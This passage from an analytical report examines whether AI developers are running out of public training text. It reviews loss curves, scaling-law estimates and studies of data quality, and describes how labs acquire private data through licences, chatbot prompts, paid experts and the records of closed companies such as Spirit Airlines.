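A simpler explanation is that OpenAI stopped making its pretraining runs much bigger for a while and then caught up. In *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that METR should have treated this as the default hypothesis. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from about March 2026, codenamed Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. According to gw, it was common knowledge that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for the two years before Spud. Once the company fixed the problem,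 it could apply two years of saved-up improvements and a large stock of unused computing power in quick succession. gw doesn't claim to be certain of this.

The 2020 scaling law allows a rough check of gw's account. It makes the loss proportional to C^(-0.05), where C is compute, so lowering GPT-4's loss of 0.91 by 0.022 takes about 1.6 times as much compute. Epoch AI estimates that compute for the industry's largest runs grows four- to fivefold a year, so the slow stretch is about what one would expect from a company that was hardly scaling up. Lowering GPT-4's loss by 0.156 would take about 40 times as much compute, which no company could add in a year. Two missed years of four- to fivefold growth would account for 16 to 25 times, and better data and methods could plausibly supply the rest. The exponent comes from much smaller models trained on web text, so the calculation shows only that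 the account is plausible.

Anthropic's figures support the same conclusion. Kaplan published the company's loss curve on 4 December 2026, and it also falls over time. Techkoll reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss, too, seems to have fallen faster in 2026. The change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss was already falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. Both companies have access to the same public web, so if a general shortage of text had caused OpenAI's flat stretch, Anthropic's loss should have flattened too. However, Anthropic may have had better private sources, such as its scanned books. The companies also measured loss on different text, so the sizes of the falls are not directly comparable.

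### The limits of one collection of code

OpenAI scored its models on a single collection of its own code, which it admits is small. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for the new tokenizer that OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o. He also reports that Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts this. Developers have been putting more code into their training data, which may also be distorting the curve, since it would lower the loss on code even if the models had hardly improved at predicting other text. Raschka, who is more optimistic about the curve, also expects some future gains to come from working out how much code to include.

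OpenAI's plot also leaves out compute, which matters more for the question of a shortage. It shows loss against time, and Raschka wishes for the same plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. A model trained on too little text would have a higher loss than the scaling law predicts for its compute. Without the compute figures, an outsider can't distinguish such a model from one that OpenAI trained with little compute.

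Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tested whether code is a misleading measure. He measured the perplexity of the pretrained models behind 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, on web text, code and a miscellaneous mix. He used only text from after the models' training data ended, so they could not have memorised it. The three perplexities correlated strongly.

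This makes it less likely that OpenAI's choice of code distorts the overall trend. But Ivanov's models ranged from 8 billion to a trillion parameters, and larger models usually predict every kind of text better, so differences in size may explain much of the correlation. The correlation therefore doesn't establish that loss on web text also began to fall seven times faster at OpenAI in 2026.

### Compute below the forecast

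The strongest evidence against an early shortage is how little compute some leading models have used. Anthropic's limit of 10^26 FLOP for most of its 2026 Claude models, some of which advanced the frontier, is a twentieth of what the run-out forecast assumed for the largest run in early 2026. The number of tokens a developer can train on with this much compute depends on how heavily it overtrains.

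| Tokens per parameter | Parameters of a dense model | Tokens processed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (compute-optimal) | 910 billion | 18 trillion |
| 100 (overtrained 5-fold) | 410 billion | 41 trillion |
| 2,000 (overtrained 100-fold) | 91 billion | 180 trillion |

The forecast's trend line rises from 58 trillion tokens at the start of 2026 to about 130 trillion by December. A model that Anthropic overtrained fivefold would therefore have used less text than the forecast for any point in the year, and well under half of the usable public web.

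The table assumes that all 10^26 FLOP went into pretraining a dense model on text. If reinforcement learning took half of the compute, the token counts would all fall by 29%, while a mixture-of-experts design would raise them. The limit covers only some Claude models and no other company's models.

The ratio of tokens to parameters is the weakest assumption. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, write that frontier models are up to 100 times overtrained, partly because reinforcement learning also requires running the model a great deal. They mention this in passing and don't show a measurement. If they are right, a run of 10^26 FLOP would go through the usable web nearly twice, but the second pass would be only slightly less useful than the first.

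A shortage of text doesn't explain why developers kept their runs small if they were training compute-optimal models, since 100 trillion tokens would be enough for a run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP, 30 times Anthropic's limit. But a single pass over the same text takes only 3 × 10^25 FLOP for a model overtrained 100-fold, so a developer who wanted a small model and a single pass could already have run out of text. Kaplan attributes the modest budgets to algorithmic progress, which he says has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years, so each Claude model could do more with the same compute.

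### Better data or better models

Patel, a podcast host, and Han tried to measure how much of this progress came from data. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a public text dataset and an open training recipe that used that year's publicly known advances in network design and optimisation. The recipes range from GPT-2's in 2019 to OLMo-2's. The earliest dataset is OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens of pages that Reddit users had linked to, and the latest is Ultra-FineWeb, a far larger crawl filtered by a trained classifier. They then trained models using combinations of recipes and datasets from different years, with up to 10^19 FLOP per model.

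They could not compare the models by loss, because the models had trained on different kinds of text. Instead, they used OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks with mostly multiple-choice questions, and calculated how much each improvement reduced the compute needed to reach the same score.

| Source of the gain, 2019 to 2025 | Compute saved | Average yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| Better text | 12.0 times | 1.5 times |
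| Better model recipe | 3.7 times | 1.2 times |
| Both, if the gains multiply | 44 times | 1.9 times |

The gains from the recipe and the text were mostly independent. A model that simply added the two effects explained 88% of the variation in scores.

This result shows how much the quality of text matters, but it provides little evidence about whether text is running out. At 20 tokens per parameter, a training run of 10^19 FLOP uses about 5.8 billion tokens, fewer than even the 2019 collection contains. The experiment had enough text at that ratio, so the twelvefold gain must come from choosing better pages, not from having more of them.

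The experiment also used ten million times less compute than a 10^26 FLOP run, and Patel and Han expect the balance to change with scale. A small model has little capacity, so its developer has to choose the training data carefully, while a large model can learn the useful parts of a lot of mediocre text. They also argue that better model designs helped mainly by preventing failures that occur only in very large runs, which made those runs possible. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) makes a related point with invented numbers: mixture-of-experts might cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP and 4 at 10^25. The figure of 3.7 is therefore probably too low for frontier models, and 12 may be too high.

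Careful filtering can bring a shortage closer. A developer who kept only the best tenth of the usable web would have 10 trillion tokens. A run of 41 trillion tokens would then use each page about four times, and a run of 180 trillion would use it 18 times. The research on overfitting suggests that 18 times is too many for most models. Patel and Han cite evidence that dozens of passes over excellent text work worse than fewer passes over a larger, more ordinary collection.

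Patel and Han identify synthetic text as the main unknown. They did not test whether it can enlarge a collection without harming the model, though labs plainly use it. If it can't, they write, the main driver of pretraining progress will stall, because developers can improve a fixed stock of text only so much, but they have no particular reason to expect this. They also relay a suggestion by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, that automated researchers could learn to choose better data by trial and error, so improvements in data might speed up.

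### Similar loss, higher scores

Developers also made large gains that don't show up in pretraining loss. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Lorica credits much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz's reading of the curve gives two more such pairs. The scores below are Epoch AI's, which differ slightly from Lorica's.

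| Models with a similar pretraining loss | Earlier score | Later score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) and o3 (April 2025) | 128.8 | 147.1 | 18 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) and GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 126.2 | 153.3 | 27 |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) and GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 137.6 | 158.7 | 21 |

The best ordinary models gained about six points a year on this index. The step from GPT-4o to o3 equalled three years of that progress, and OpenAI made it in 11 months. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score has risen by 14 points a year. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI compared several trend curves on four measures of ability. It found strong evidence on three of them, including this index, that progress had sped up since 2023, apparently because of reasoning models. These models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast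 as ordinary ones.

Overall progress therefore did not slow down while OpenAI's loss was flat, and it did not visibly speed up when the loss began to fall. From GPT-5.2 in December 2025 to GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, OpenAI's score rose by 7.8 points, or about 13 a year, close to the earlier rate. According to Techkoll, METR's own capability index shows no break either. In a research note that Techkoll describes, METR suggests that this is because models also differ in how much they gain from writing out a longer chain of reasoning. Benchmarks that don't limit the length of a model's output reward this skill, so a model can score well without a better base. METR presents this as a hypothesis, and it had reviewed the note less thoroughly than its usual reports.

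Ivanov estimated how much open models improved without getting better at predicting text. He predicted each model's score from its perplexity and release date, and the fit explained 90% of the variation. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0), about half of the 13.3 points a year that the best open models gained as a group. The other half accompanied lower perplexity, which suggests that pretraining still mattered a great deal. Ivanov is unsure whether the result transfers to the closed models of the leading labs.

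### Not reached, offset, or local

The disclosures fit three explanations of why progress has continued. Developers may not have reached the limit of public text yet. They may have reached it and compensated with better filtering, synthetic text and reinforcement learning. Or they may have reached it only in some subjects and languages.

The evidence suggests that developers haven't run out of general text. Anthropic's compute figures imply token counts below the forecast unless its models are heavily overtrained, the disclosed training sets hold less than half of the usable web, and Anthropic's loss kept falling through the years when OpenAI's did not. A developer that had exhausted its text would struggle to produce falls in loss like those of 2026. The main reason for doubt is the possibility of heavy overtraining, which would mean that developers have no comfortable margin and have already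 trained on the available text more than once.

Substitution has certainly happened, but developers had other reasons for it. Reinforcement learning raised scores quickly and cheaply compared with a larger pretraining run, so companies would have used it even with unlimited text. Its success shows that a shortage need not stop progress in abilities that a computer can check, but not that text was scarce. The published figures also don't rule out that progress would have been faster with more good text.

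A shortage of only some kinds of text is more plausible, and it fits what OpenAI's researchers said about GPT-4.5. The first forecast of when data would run out put all digital books, scientific papers and code at 8.8 trillion tokens at most. These sources then made up 30% to 50% of training data. With that mix, a training run of 18 trillion tokens would need 5 to 9 trillion from them, up to about the whole supply. A run of 41 trillion would need at least 12 trillion, more than existed. Filtered web pages can make up the volume, but pages such as those from shopping sites can't replace textbooks.

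The shortage has affected mathematics and programming less, because answers can often be checked automatically and reinforcement learning can supply practice where written examples run out. Other subjects have always had little public text and have no automatic way to check answers. The web offers general advice about treating diseases but hardly any real patient records, and it explains accounting without showing how actual firms correct their books. Lower loss on code and higher benchmark scores don't show whether the shortage in these subjects has eased.

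## How much private data exists, and what would it add?

The subjects with the least public text often have plenty of private records. Hospitals keep patient files, firms keep accounts and email, and people send one another billions of messages a day. In September 2025, Trask and Strahm argued in *Unlocking a Million Times More Data for AI* that talk of "peak data" overlooks these holdings. They estimate that the world has digitised 180 to 200 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes) and that developers have trained on almost none of it. They conclude that developers are limited by access to data, not by its scarcity.

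### Checking the "million times"

Trask and Strahm list the training sets of ten models. The largest, for Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, is 180 terabytes, which would fit on a few dozen hard drives. That figure assumes 6 bytes for each of 30 trillion tokens; at 4 bytes per token, the set would take up 120 terabytes. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) uses 4 bytes per token and puts the first-stage training data of two open models, SmolLM3 and Olmo 3, at 32 and 24 terabytes.

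The gap is so large that the choice of conversion hardly matters. Dividing 180 zettabytes by 180 terabytes gives a billion, a thousand times the million in the essay's title. The million is the ratio to the Internet Archive, and Trask and Strahm later give the billion as the ratio to GPT-4's training data. They also address the objection that secretive labs may have used far more text than the disclosed datasets contain. They argue that ten to a hundred times more text would have needed that much more compute, and the labs' use of chips doesn't suggest it.

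If all 180 zettabytes were text, they would contain 4.5 × 10^22 tokens, 150 million times the effective stock of 300 trillion tokens. The forecast date for running out of data would then move from 2028 to about 2050.

### What the zettabytes contain

Statista's figure of more than 180 zettabytes is a projection of the data that people and machines would create, capture, copy and consume in 2025 alone, not a store of documents. Such figures go back to the Global DataSphere, a yearly estimate by the market-research firm IDC (IDC, 2025). *Flying Blind in a 17 PB/s Data Storm* (Larini, 2026), a talk by IDC's chief executive, put the 2025 figure at 6.9 petabytes a second, or about 218 zettabytes for the year.

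According to Datanami's *Global DataSphere to Hit 175 Zettabytes by 2025, IDC Says*, IDC's tally doesn't distinguish between creating, copying and using data. A film that a million households stream therefore adds far more to the total than the size of the film. Larini says that only one part in ten is original content. Help Net Security's *How much of the data created and replicated should be stored?* reports IDC's finding that less than 2% of the 64.2 zettabytes created or copied in 2020 survived into 2021.

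If both shares apply to 180 zettabytes, 0.36 zettabytes of original data remain from one year. The estimate is crude because the two shares come from different years and may overlap. But 0.36 zettabytes is two million times the size of Llama 4 Behemoth's training set, so a claim of "a million times more data" holds if data is measured in bytes.

Much of this data is probably not text. IDC projected that connected devices would create 79.4 zettabytes in 2025, over 40% of all data created that year, and that most of it would come from video equipment such as surveillance cameras. Text's share may still be larger than this suggests. *What Is the Content of the World's Technologically Mediated Information and Communication* (Hilbert, 2014) estimated that text grew from 0.3% of the information flowing through the world's communication channels in 1986 to almost 30% in 2007. However, it measured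 all information after ideal compression, which shrinks video far more than text, and it counted every letter and number in a database as text. Its figures also end before streaming video became common.

Human writing can be only a tiny fraction of this data. If all eight billion people wrote a thousand words a day, they would produce about 3.7 quadrillion tokens a year, or 15 petabytes, which is less than a ten-millionth of 180 zettabytes. The rest must be copies, pictures, sound, or machine-generated records such as card payments and sensor readings. Some of those records are valuable, but a language model can't use them as a substitute for prose. Hilbert cites reports that financial firms and card providers were discarding 80 to 90% of the data they generated.

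### Counting private text from below

Villalobos and colleagues based their estimate on what people type. For Facebook, they assumed that three billion users each make one post and five comments a month, averaging 60 tokens per post and 26 per comment. They rounded the result up to 10 trillion tokens a year, or 100 trillion over a decade. They made similar estimates for Instagram (8 trillion), Twitter (17 trillion) and Reddit (0.6 trillion), then divided each by the platform's share of web traffic to estimate the total for all closed platforms.

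The four estimates range from 140 trillion to 3,000 trillion tokens, with a geometric mean of 760 trillion. The researchers expect the mean to be right only to within a factor of ten. They included Reddit, which is public, as a check.

For messaging, they used the 100 billion messages a day that Meta's apps carried in 2020 and a study that found an average of 5.66 words per WhatsApp message. They converted this average to 4.5 tokens and got 165 trillion tokens a year. The conversion is backwards, because a token is shorter than a word, so a message should have more tokens than words. At 0.8 words per token, the average message has about 7 tokens, and the total is 260 trillion a year.

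Email may be larger still. If a tenth of the roughly 100 trillion emails sent each year are unique and contain 50 words, they add 625 trillion tokens a year. The researchers left email out of their headline figure. They started with a high estimate of a quadrillion tokens for the indexed web and added about a quadrillion each for platforms and messaging. This triples the total stock, which they calculate would delay the run-out date by about a year and a half.

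The delay is short because demand grows so fast. If a developer's training sets grow 2.4-fold a year, tripling the stock delays exhaustion by ln 3 ÷ ln 2.4, or 1.25 years, and the slow growth of the stock itself adds another month. The table applies the same formula to more generous assumptions, adding each amount in full to the effective public stock without filtering for quality.

| Private text added to the 300 trillion tokens | Tokens added | Delay |
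|---|---|---|
| Closed platforms | 0.76 quadrillion | 1.5 years |
| Platforms, plus ten years of messages on Meta's apps | 3.3 quadrillion | 3 years |
| Platforms and messages, plus ten years of unique email | 9.6 quadrillion | 4 years |
| A thousand words a day from everyone on Earth for ten years | 37 quadrillion | 6 years |

Even the amount in the last row, which is more than people write, would not sustain 2.4-fold annual growth in demand far past 2033. Private text delays exhaustion longer if demand grows slowly. If demand grows by a factor of 1.55 a year, roughly what the supply of chips supports, tripling the stock delays exhaustion by almost three years.

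Villalobos and colleagues doubt that private text could extend the supply of training data by even a year and a half. Training on it would gravely violate the privacy of people who never expected their words to be used this way, and would probably bring lawsuits. They also think social media posts are substantially worse training text than web pages. Private messages may be worse still, since a model learns little from a few words that only the sender and recipient understand.

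The text is also split among companies that compete with one another. Meta owns both Facebook and Instagram, which by these estimates hold about 108 trillion tokens of posts and comments. Adding all of them to the public stock would delay the exhaustion of training data by four or five months, but only for Meta. Meta can't read WhatsApp messages, because the app encrypts them between users' phones.

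Chatbot prompts are a newer source of private data. OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* puts ChatGPT's traffic in 2025 at about 2.5 billion prompts a day. If the average prompt had 100 tokens, which is only a guess, OpenAI would receive 91 trillion tokens a year, nearly as much as the usable public web contains. Training on one year of prompts would delay the exhaustion of public data by about four months.

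OpenMined, a non-profit that Trask leads, builds tools for sharing private data, so it has an interest in the optimistic case. But its article relies less on the volume of private data than on its relevance, an argument that doesn't depend on the zettabyte figures. It argues that the data needed for specialised products sits inside organisations, such as the health records scattered among hospitals, insurers, biobanks and patients. Trask and Strahm similarly write that firms constantly check their own records because they depend on them, so even a small fraction could be very valuable for specialised uses.

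### Why a small corpus barely moves the general loss

In the Chinchilla scaling law, private data affects the predicted loss only by increasing the number of training tokens, D. With the corrected constants, the penalty for limited data is 2085/D^0.366, or 0.0243 for a developer with 30 trillion tokens. Adding a trillion private tokens lowers the predicted loss by 0.0003. Adding 151 billion, the size of one of the largest collections of medical records used for training, lowers it by 0.00004. The gap in loss between Gopher and Chinchilla was 0.08, about two thousand times the reduction from the medical records.

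The law assumes every token is equally useful and predicts average loss on general text. Suppose clinical notes make up a thousandth of the test text, and a private corpus lowers the loss on those notes by 1.0, a huge improvement. The average loss falls by only 0.001. A developer looking at average loss would hardly notice the change, even though a hospital would find the model very different.

The table applies the same formula to one subject at a time to show where a private corpus can matter. It gives the effect of adding 100 billion private tokens to different amounts of existing text.

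| Existing text | Fall in the data penalty |
|---|---|
| 30 trillion tokens of general text | 0.1% |
| 1 trillion tokens on the subject | 3% |
| 100 billion tokens on the subject | 22% |
| 10 billion tokens on the subject | 58% |

These percentages overstate the gain for a real model, because they assume that it learns a subject only from text about that subject. A model trained on the whole web has learned English, arithmetic and some anatomy before it is trained on patients' notes. Experiments are needed to measure how much a small specialised corpus adds to a large general one.

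### Mixing scarce text with plentiful text

Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, ran more than 2,000 training runs on this question at Apple. In the main set-up, German stood in for the scarce corpus. They limited it to between 50 million and 1 billion unique tokens and mixed it with English web text that never ran out. They varied the share of German and measured the loss on held-out German. They repeated the experiment with French, Swahili, mathematical web pages, Wikipedia and scientific papers, in models with 101 million to 805 million parameters.

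The scarce German text could be repeated far more often in these mixtures than on its own. Earlier work on a single repeated corpus had led developers to stop at about four epochs, but here the German loss was lowest after as many as 15 to 20. The English text supplies new material at every step, which makes it harder for the model to memorise the German.

A small share of the training run is enough for a model to read a small dataset about 20 times. The smallest model, with 101 million parameters, processed about 10 billion tokens, and the best share for 50 million tokens of German was 9.5%, or 19 readings. The model with 539 million parameters processed 54 billion tokens, and a share of 1.9% gave about 20 readings. Beyond the best number of readings, the loss on German rose again. It rose sooner in larger models, but they still reached a lower loss before that.

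Sedova and colleagues summarised the results in a law for the loss on the scarce subject:

L = E + A/D_eff^α + γ × h, where D_eff = (1 − h) × D_total + τ × D_T.

h is the share of scarce text in the mixture, and D_total is the number of tokens processed. D_T is the effective data in the scarce text, counted much as in the 2023 law, so it levels off as the text is repeated. The constant τ sets how much a scarce token counts relative to a general one, and γ sets a penalty for giving the scarce text a larger share. The general text contributes (1 − h) × D_total, which never levels off, so the effective data can keep growing after repeating the scarce text adds little.

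The researchers fitted the law to the first half of each run and used it to predict the second half. For German, it explained 95% of the variation, compared with 78% for a version that counted repeated tokens as new. The 2023 formula, which does not distinguish between the two kinds of text, did far worse than guessing the average.

The law is less reliable for choosing the best mixture. In the median case, a developer who used the mixture it predicted to be best would have wasted 26% of the training tokens compared with the best mixture in hindsight. For a German model larger than any used to fit the law, the waste was 58%.

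Enlarging the scarce corpus also improved the model's scores on seven sets of questions translated into German, where guessing would score a little under 30%.

| Unique German tokens | Average score, 101 million parameters | Average score, 539 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 37.2% | 38.8% |
| 100 million | 37.9% | 40.1% |
| 500 million | 38.5% | 41.8% |
| 1 billion | 38.6% | 42.6% |

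Going from 50 million to 1 billion tokens raised the larger model's score by 3.8 points and the smaller model's by 1.4. A billion tokens is 1/30,000 of Llama 4's training set. Absolute scores are low because the models are tiny. English scores fell as the share of German rose.

Being too selective can also hurt. In a separate test with models of about 100 million parameters, Sedova and colleagues ranked web pages by quality and used the best ones as the scarce corpus. The top 1% contained only 26 million tokens and gave a loss of 2.80 after 30 billion training tokens. A larger set, from the 90th to the 99th percentile, gave a lower loss of 2.33. When the researchers cut every set to the same size, the highest-quality pages gave the lowest loss. With ten times as much text in each set, the pages from the 95th to the 99th percentile did best throughout, and models trained on the top 1% alone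 still overfitted because they repeated it too often. The owner of a small archive should therefore usually include the slightly less relevant records too.

The German text in these experiments was public, and the researchers limited how much of it they used. Every model had fewer than a billion parameters, and Sedova and colleagues say they don't know whether their fitted exponents hold for models with several billion.

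### Medical records

Medical records allow a direct test with data that really are private. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025) used Cosmos, a pool of records from 310 health systems that use software made by the American company Epic. The study turned the histories of 118 million patients, stripped of identifying details, into sequences of events such as diagnoses, prescriptions, laboratory results and the passage of time. These came to only 151 billion tokens, or about 1,300 per patient. At 4 bytes per token, the whole dataset would take up about 600 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop.

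The researchers trained models called Comet from scratch to predict the next event in a patient's history, as a language model predicts the next token. To estimate a patient's risk of an event, they have a Comet model continue the patient's history many times and count how often the event occurs. They compared these forecasts with those of models trained specifically for each task.

The largest Comet model scored 0.770 at predicting hospital readmission within 30 days, and the best specialised model scored 0.717. The score is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who was readmitted than to one who wasn't, so random guessing would score 0.5. Larger versions of Comet generally did better. Comet matched or beat the specialised models on most of the 78 tasks, but it did worse on every diagnosis task for patients treated for high cholesterol, and the researchers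 could not explain why.

The specialised models were trained on the same pool of records, so the comparison shows the benefit of a large general-purpose medical model, not of private data over public data. No public collection of this size exists for comparing the two. Comet also processed only coded events, not text, so its results are weak evidence about what records would add to a language model.

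The study found scaling laws very similar to those for text. The best model size grew as C^0.52 and the best number of training tokens as C^0.51, where C is compute. But the best ratio was about 1,000 tokens per parameter, fifty times the Chinchilla figure. The largest Comet model, with a billion parameters, processed 1.7 trillion tokens, which took about a dozen passes over its training records. The largest pool of its kind was already too small to train a model of that size without repeating data.

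The researchers got even that much only by pooling data from 310 health systems. Each system contributed about half a billion tokens on average, in the same range as the German corpora in the Apple study.

Evidence on doctors' notes bears more directly on language models, because the notes are prose. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) compared 12 models on three tasks that used notes from hospital records. Smaller models pretrained on clinical text matched or beat much larger ones trained on general text. This shows that the smaller models learned something from clinical text that the larger models' extra size and general text did not fully replace. General models have improved a lot since then, so the result doesn't show that a specialised model would beat the best general ones of 2026.

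### Which private data the argument supports

Scaling laws give little reason to seek private text for its volume. Only posts and messages are plentiful enough to lower a model's general loss noticeably, and they are low in quality, hard to obtain lawfully and split among rival companies. The case is much stronger for private records on subjects that the public web covers thinly, such as clinical notes. Contracts, engineering reports and company accounts may be worth seeking for the same reason, but the measured examples in this report come from medicine.

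The size of a corpus still matters within a subject. In the Apple experiments, a corpus of a few hundred million tokens was clearly more useful than one of 50 million. A single clinic's files may therefore be too small unless the clinic pools them with others.

Devoting part of a training run to clinical text would modestly reduce a model's general ability. Suppose 20 passes over a corpus of 151 billion tokens of clinical prose took up a tenth of a 30-trillion-token run. If those tokens did nothing to improve the model outside medicine, the Chinchilla law predicts that its general loss would rise by about 0.001. This assumes that a frontier model could train on the corpus 20 times with as little harm as the small models did.

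Sensor readings, payment records and camera footage make up most of the zettabytes. Comet suggests that a model built for one kind of record can learn a great deal from it. But it is unknown whether such records would improve a general language model, and their volume doesn't indicate whether they would.

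## How do developers get private data today?

The owners of useful private records seldom give them away. Developers license archives, train on what people type into their chatbots, hire professionals to write and grade, and buy the files of companies that have closed. China's government also plans to build its own datasets.

### Licences from publishers and platforms

*A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 73 publicly reported deals, most of them from 2023 to 2025. News accounts for 26, images for 16, academic work for 15 and material posted by users for 14. OpenAI was the buyer in 24 and Google in six. Only 16 deals have a public price, including the following.

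| Seller | Buyer | Reported price |
|---|---|---|
| News Corp | OpenAI | $250 million over five years |
| Tempus, a medical-data company | Undisclosed | $72.8 million |
| Taylor & Francis, an academic publisher | Undisclosed | $65 million |
| Reddit | Google | $60 million a year |
| Shutterstock, an image library | Amazon, Apple, Google and OpenAI | $25–50 million each |
| HarperCollins | Undisclosed | $2,500 a book |

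The disclosed prices add up to $677 million. That total is a poor estimate of the market's size because it counts five years of payments to News Corp but only one year of Google's payments to Reddit, and it uses the bottom of each price range. The catalogue also omits confidential deals and over-represents American deals.

Much of this material was already on the public web. For news articles and forum posts, a developer is mostly paying for permission, which protects it from copyright claims. The Tempus deal is closer to a purchase of private data.

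Little of the money reaches the people who wrote the material. Only six of the 73 deals share revenue with them. Reddit reported $203 million from licensing its data by early 2024 and paid nothing to the volunteers who wrote the posts.

### Conversations with chatbots

Developers also collect private text, at no extra cost, from the prompts users type into their chatbots. Whether a developer may train on these prompts usually depends on a setting that few people change. These were the defaults for personal accounts in late 2025.

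| Service | Default | How to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | OpenAI trained on conversations | Switch off "Improve the model for everyone", or use a temporary chat |
| Claude | Anthropic trained on conversations | Switch off the option in the privacy settings |
| Gemini | Google trained on saved conversations | Switch off "Keep Activity" |
| Meta AI | Meta trained on conversations and on adults' public posts | Europeans could send an objection form; Americans had no equivalent |

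Until August 2025, Anthropic did not train on ordinary users' chats by default. It then asked users to choose whether to allow training, with the switch already set to "on", and extended storage from 30 days to as much as five years for those who left it on. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all excluded business customers' data by default, so businesses get more protection than people who use a chatbot at home. Switching the setting off affects only future training, because a developer cannot simply delete one person's words from a finished model.

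Jia and colleagues list Google, Adobe, Snap, X and Meta among the other platforms that have rewritten their terms to allow similar uses, even though the US Federal Trade Commission had warned in 2024 that changing terms quietly could be deceptive.

### Paid experts and recorded work

Companies often refuse to sell the records that developers want most. Brendan Foody, the chief executive of Mercor, which recruits professionals for AI developers, argued at a conference in 2025 that Goldman Sachs, for example, has little wish to see models that can do its work. Developers therefore hire former senior employees of banks, consultancies and law firms, according to *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share* (2025).

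These people write tasks and model answers, and grade a model's output. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for attorneys in October 2026. Mascarenhas, in *The One-Year-Old Startup Notching Data Deals For Model Makers*, credits two other companies, Scale AI and Surge, with proving that a market for such answers exists.

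Developers now spend heavily on hired experts. The recruiter Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than a year earlier, and 91% of it came from developers of foundation models. 茄子 (2026) summarises these figures in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, from a financial document seen by the news site The Information. About two thirds of the revenue, some $410 million, goes to the experts. That equals 60% of the disclosed value of all the licences in Jia and colleagues' catalogue.

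Robot developers use recordings of people at work. Lorica describes a system that turned about 1,900 hours of first-person video into more than 18,000 hours of training data suited to robots.

### The files of closed companies

Developers want company records to train agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps. Suppose an employee can't log in to a website. The support ticket records the complaint, the chat messages show engineers working out the cause, an email gives the solution, and the code repository contains the fix. Together, these records show how people solved the problem, which a public web page rarely does.

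财联社, a Chinese financial news service, reports in *报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了* (2026) that Mercor offered the start-up Warmly up to $300,000 for its Slack messages, code, project records, documents and transcripts of staff meetings. The offer came eight days after Warmly announced, in late June 2026, that the software company HubSpot would buy it. Warmly's founder, Max Greenwald, refused this offer and several similar ones.

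Protege helps firms work out whether they can sell their internal data. According to the same report, it had handled at least $100 million of deals by mid-August 2026, compared with about $30 million in the same period of 2025. These figures are the value of the deals, not Protege's income. Its chief executive, Bobby Samuels, says that AI labs have largely finished scraping the internet and now need records of real people dealing with one another. Samuels has an interest in this view, and the disclosed training sets don't support his claim about scraping.

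Companies that help start-ups close down now also broker sales of their data. SimpleClosure sells both source code and "workspace data", meaning messages, documents, designs and tickets. It had arranged more than 150 such deals by October 2026 and expected to return over $10 million to start-ups by the end of the year, according to *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026). These totals suggest that a typical deal brings in tens of thousands of dollars. One founder, Keelan Miskell, received about $25,000 for the code of a cryptocurrency start-up and expected another $15,000 for its workspace data. Miskell was glad that two and a half years of work were "worth something to someone somewhere", as quoted in SmarterArticles' *Your Commits Are for Sale* (2026). Prices for the chat and email archives of defunct start-ups had reached $100,000 by the spring, according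 to Gizmodo's *Failed Companies Are Selling Old Slack Chats and Email Archives*.

Larger buyers followed. In June 2026 Google invited some developers of popular Android apps to sell it their code, in an email that did not mention AI. In October the data company micro1 said it would spend $1 billion on company data within 12 months, with financing from Citi and Hercules (Constantin, 2026, *micro1 commits $1bn to company data for AI agents, financed by Citi*).

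Spirit Airlines stopped flying in May 2026. In August, *Google pays $10M for Spirit Airlines emails, chats, documents* (Bomey, 2026) reported that Google had won the airline's internal records at a bankruptcy auction and would use them to improve its AI models. Google opened the bidding at $5 million and Mercor then bid $5.2 million, according to *谷歌花1000万美元买下破产公司数据 聊天记录也能成为值钱资产* (快科技, 2026). The sale was expected to exclude customers' data.

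Spirit's lawyers first counted about 100 million emails and 500 million chat messages. Novaknown's *Spirit Email Messages Auctioned to Google for AI Training* (2026) divides the $10 million price by that count to get 1.7 cents a message. A court filing in November raised the count to 1.9 billion emails and 664 million chat items, which lowers the price to 0.4 cents. None of the money goes to the employees who wrote the messages. If Spirit had divided it equally among the 175,658 people in its employee records, each would have received $57.

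### China's national datasets

Chinese developers have an additional reason to look beyond the web. *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026) cites figures from the web-survey company W3Techs showing that Chinese accounts for only 1.3% of web content and English for nearly half. If that share held for text, the usable public web would contain about 1.3 trillion tokens of Chinese, a small fraction of the 36 trillion tokens that Alibaba used to train Qwen3. W3Techs counts websites, not words, so the true amount could be quite different.

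Much Chinese writing is on WeChat and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and neither shares its data with outside developers. Some Chinese publishers have also begun to forbid AI training on their work.

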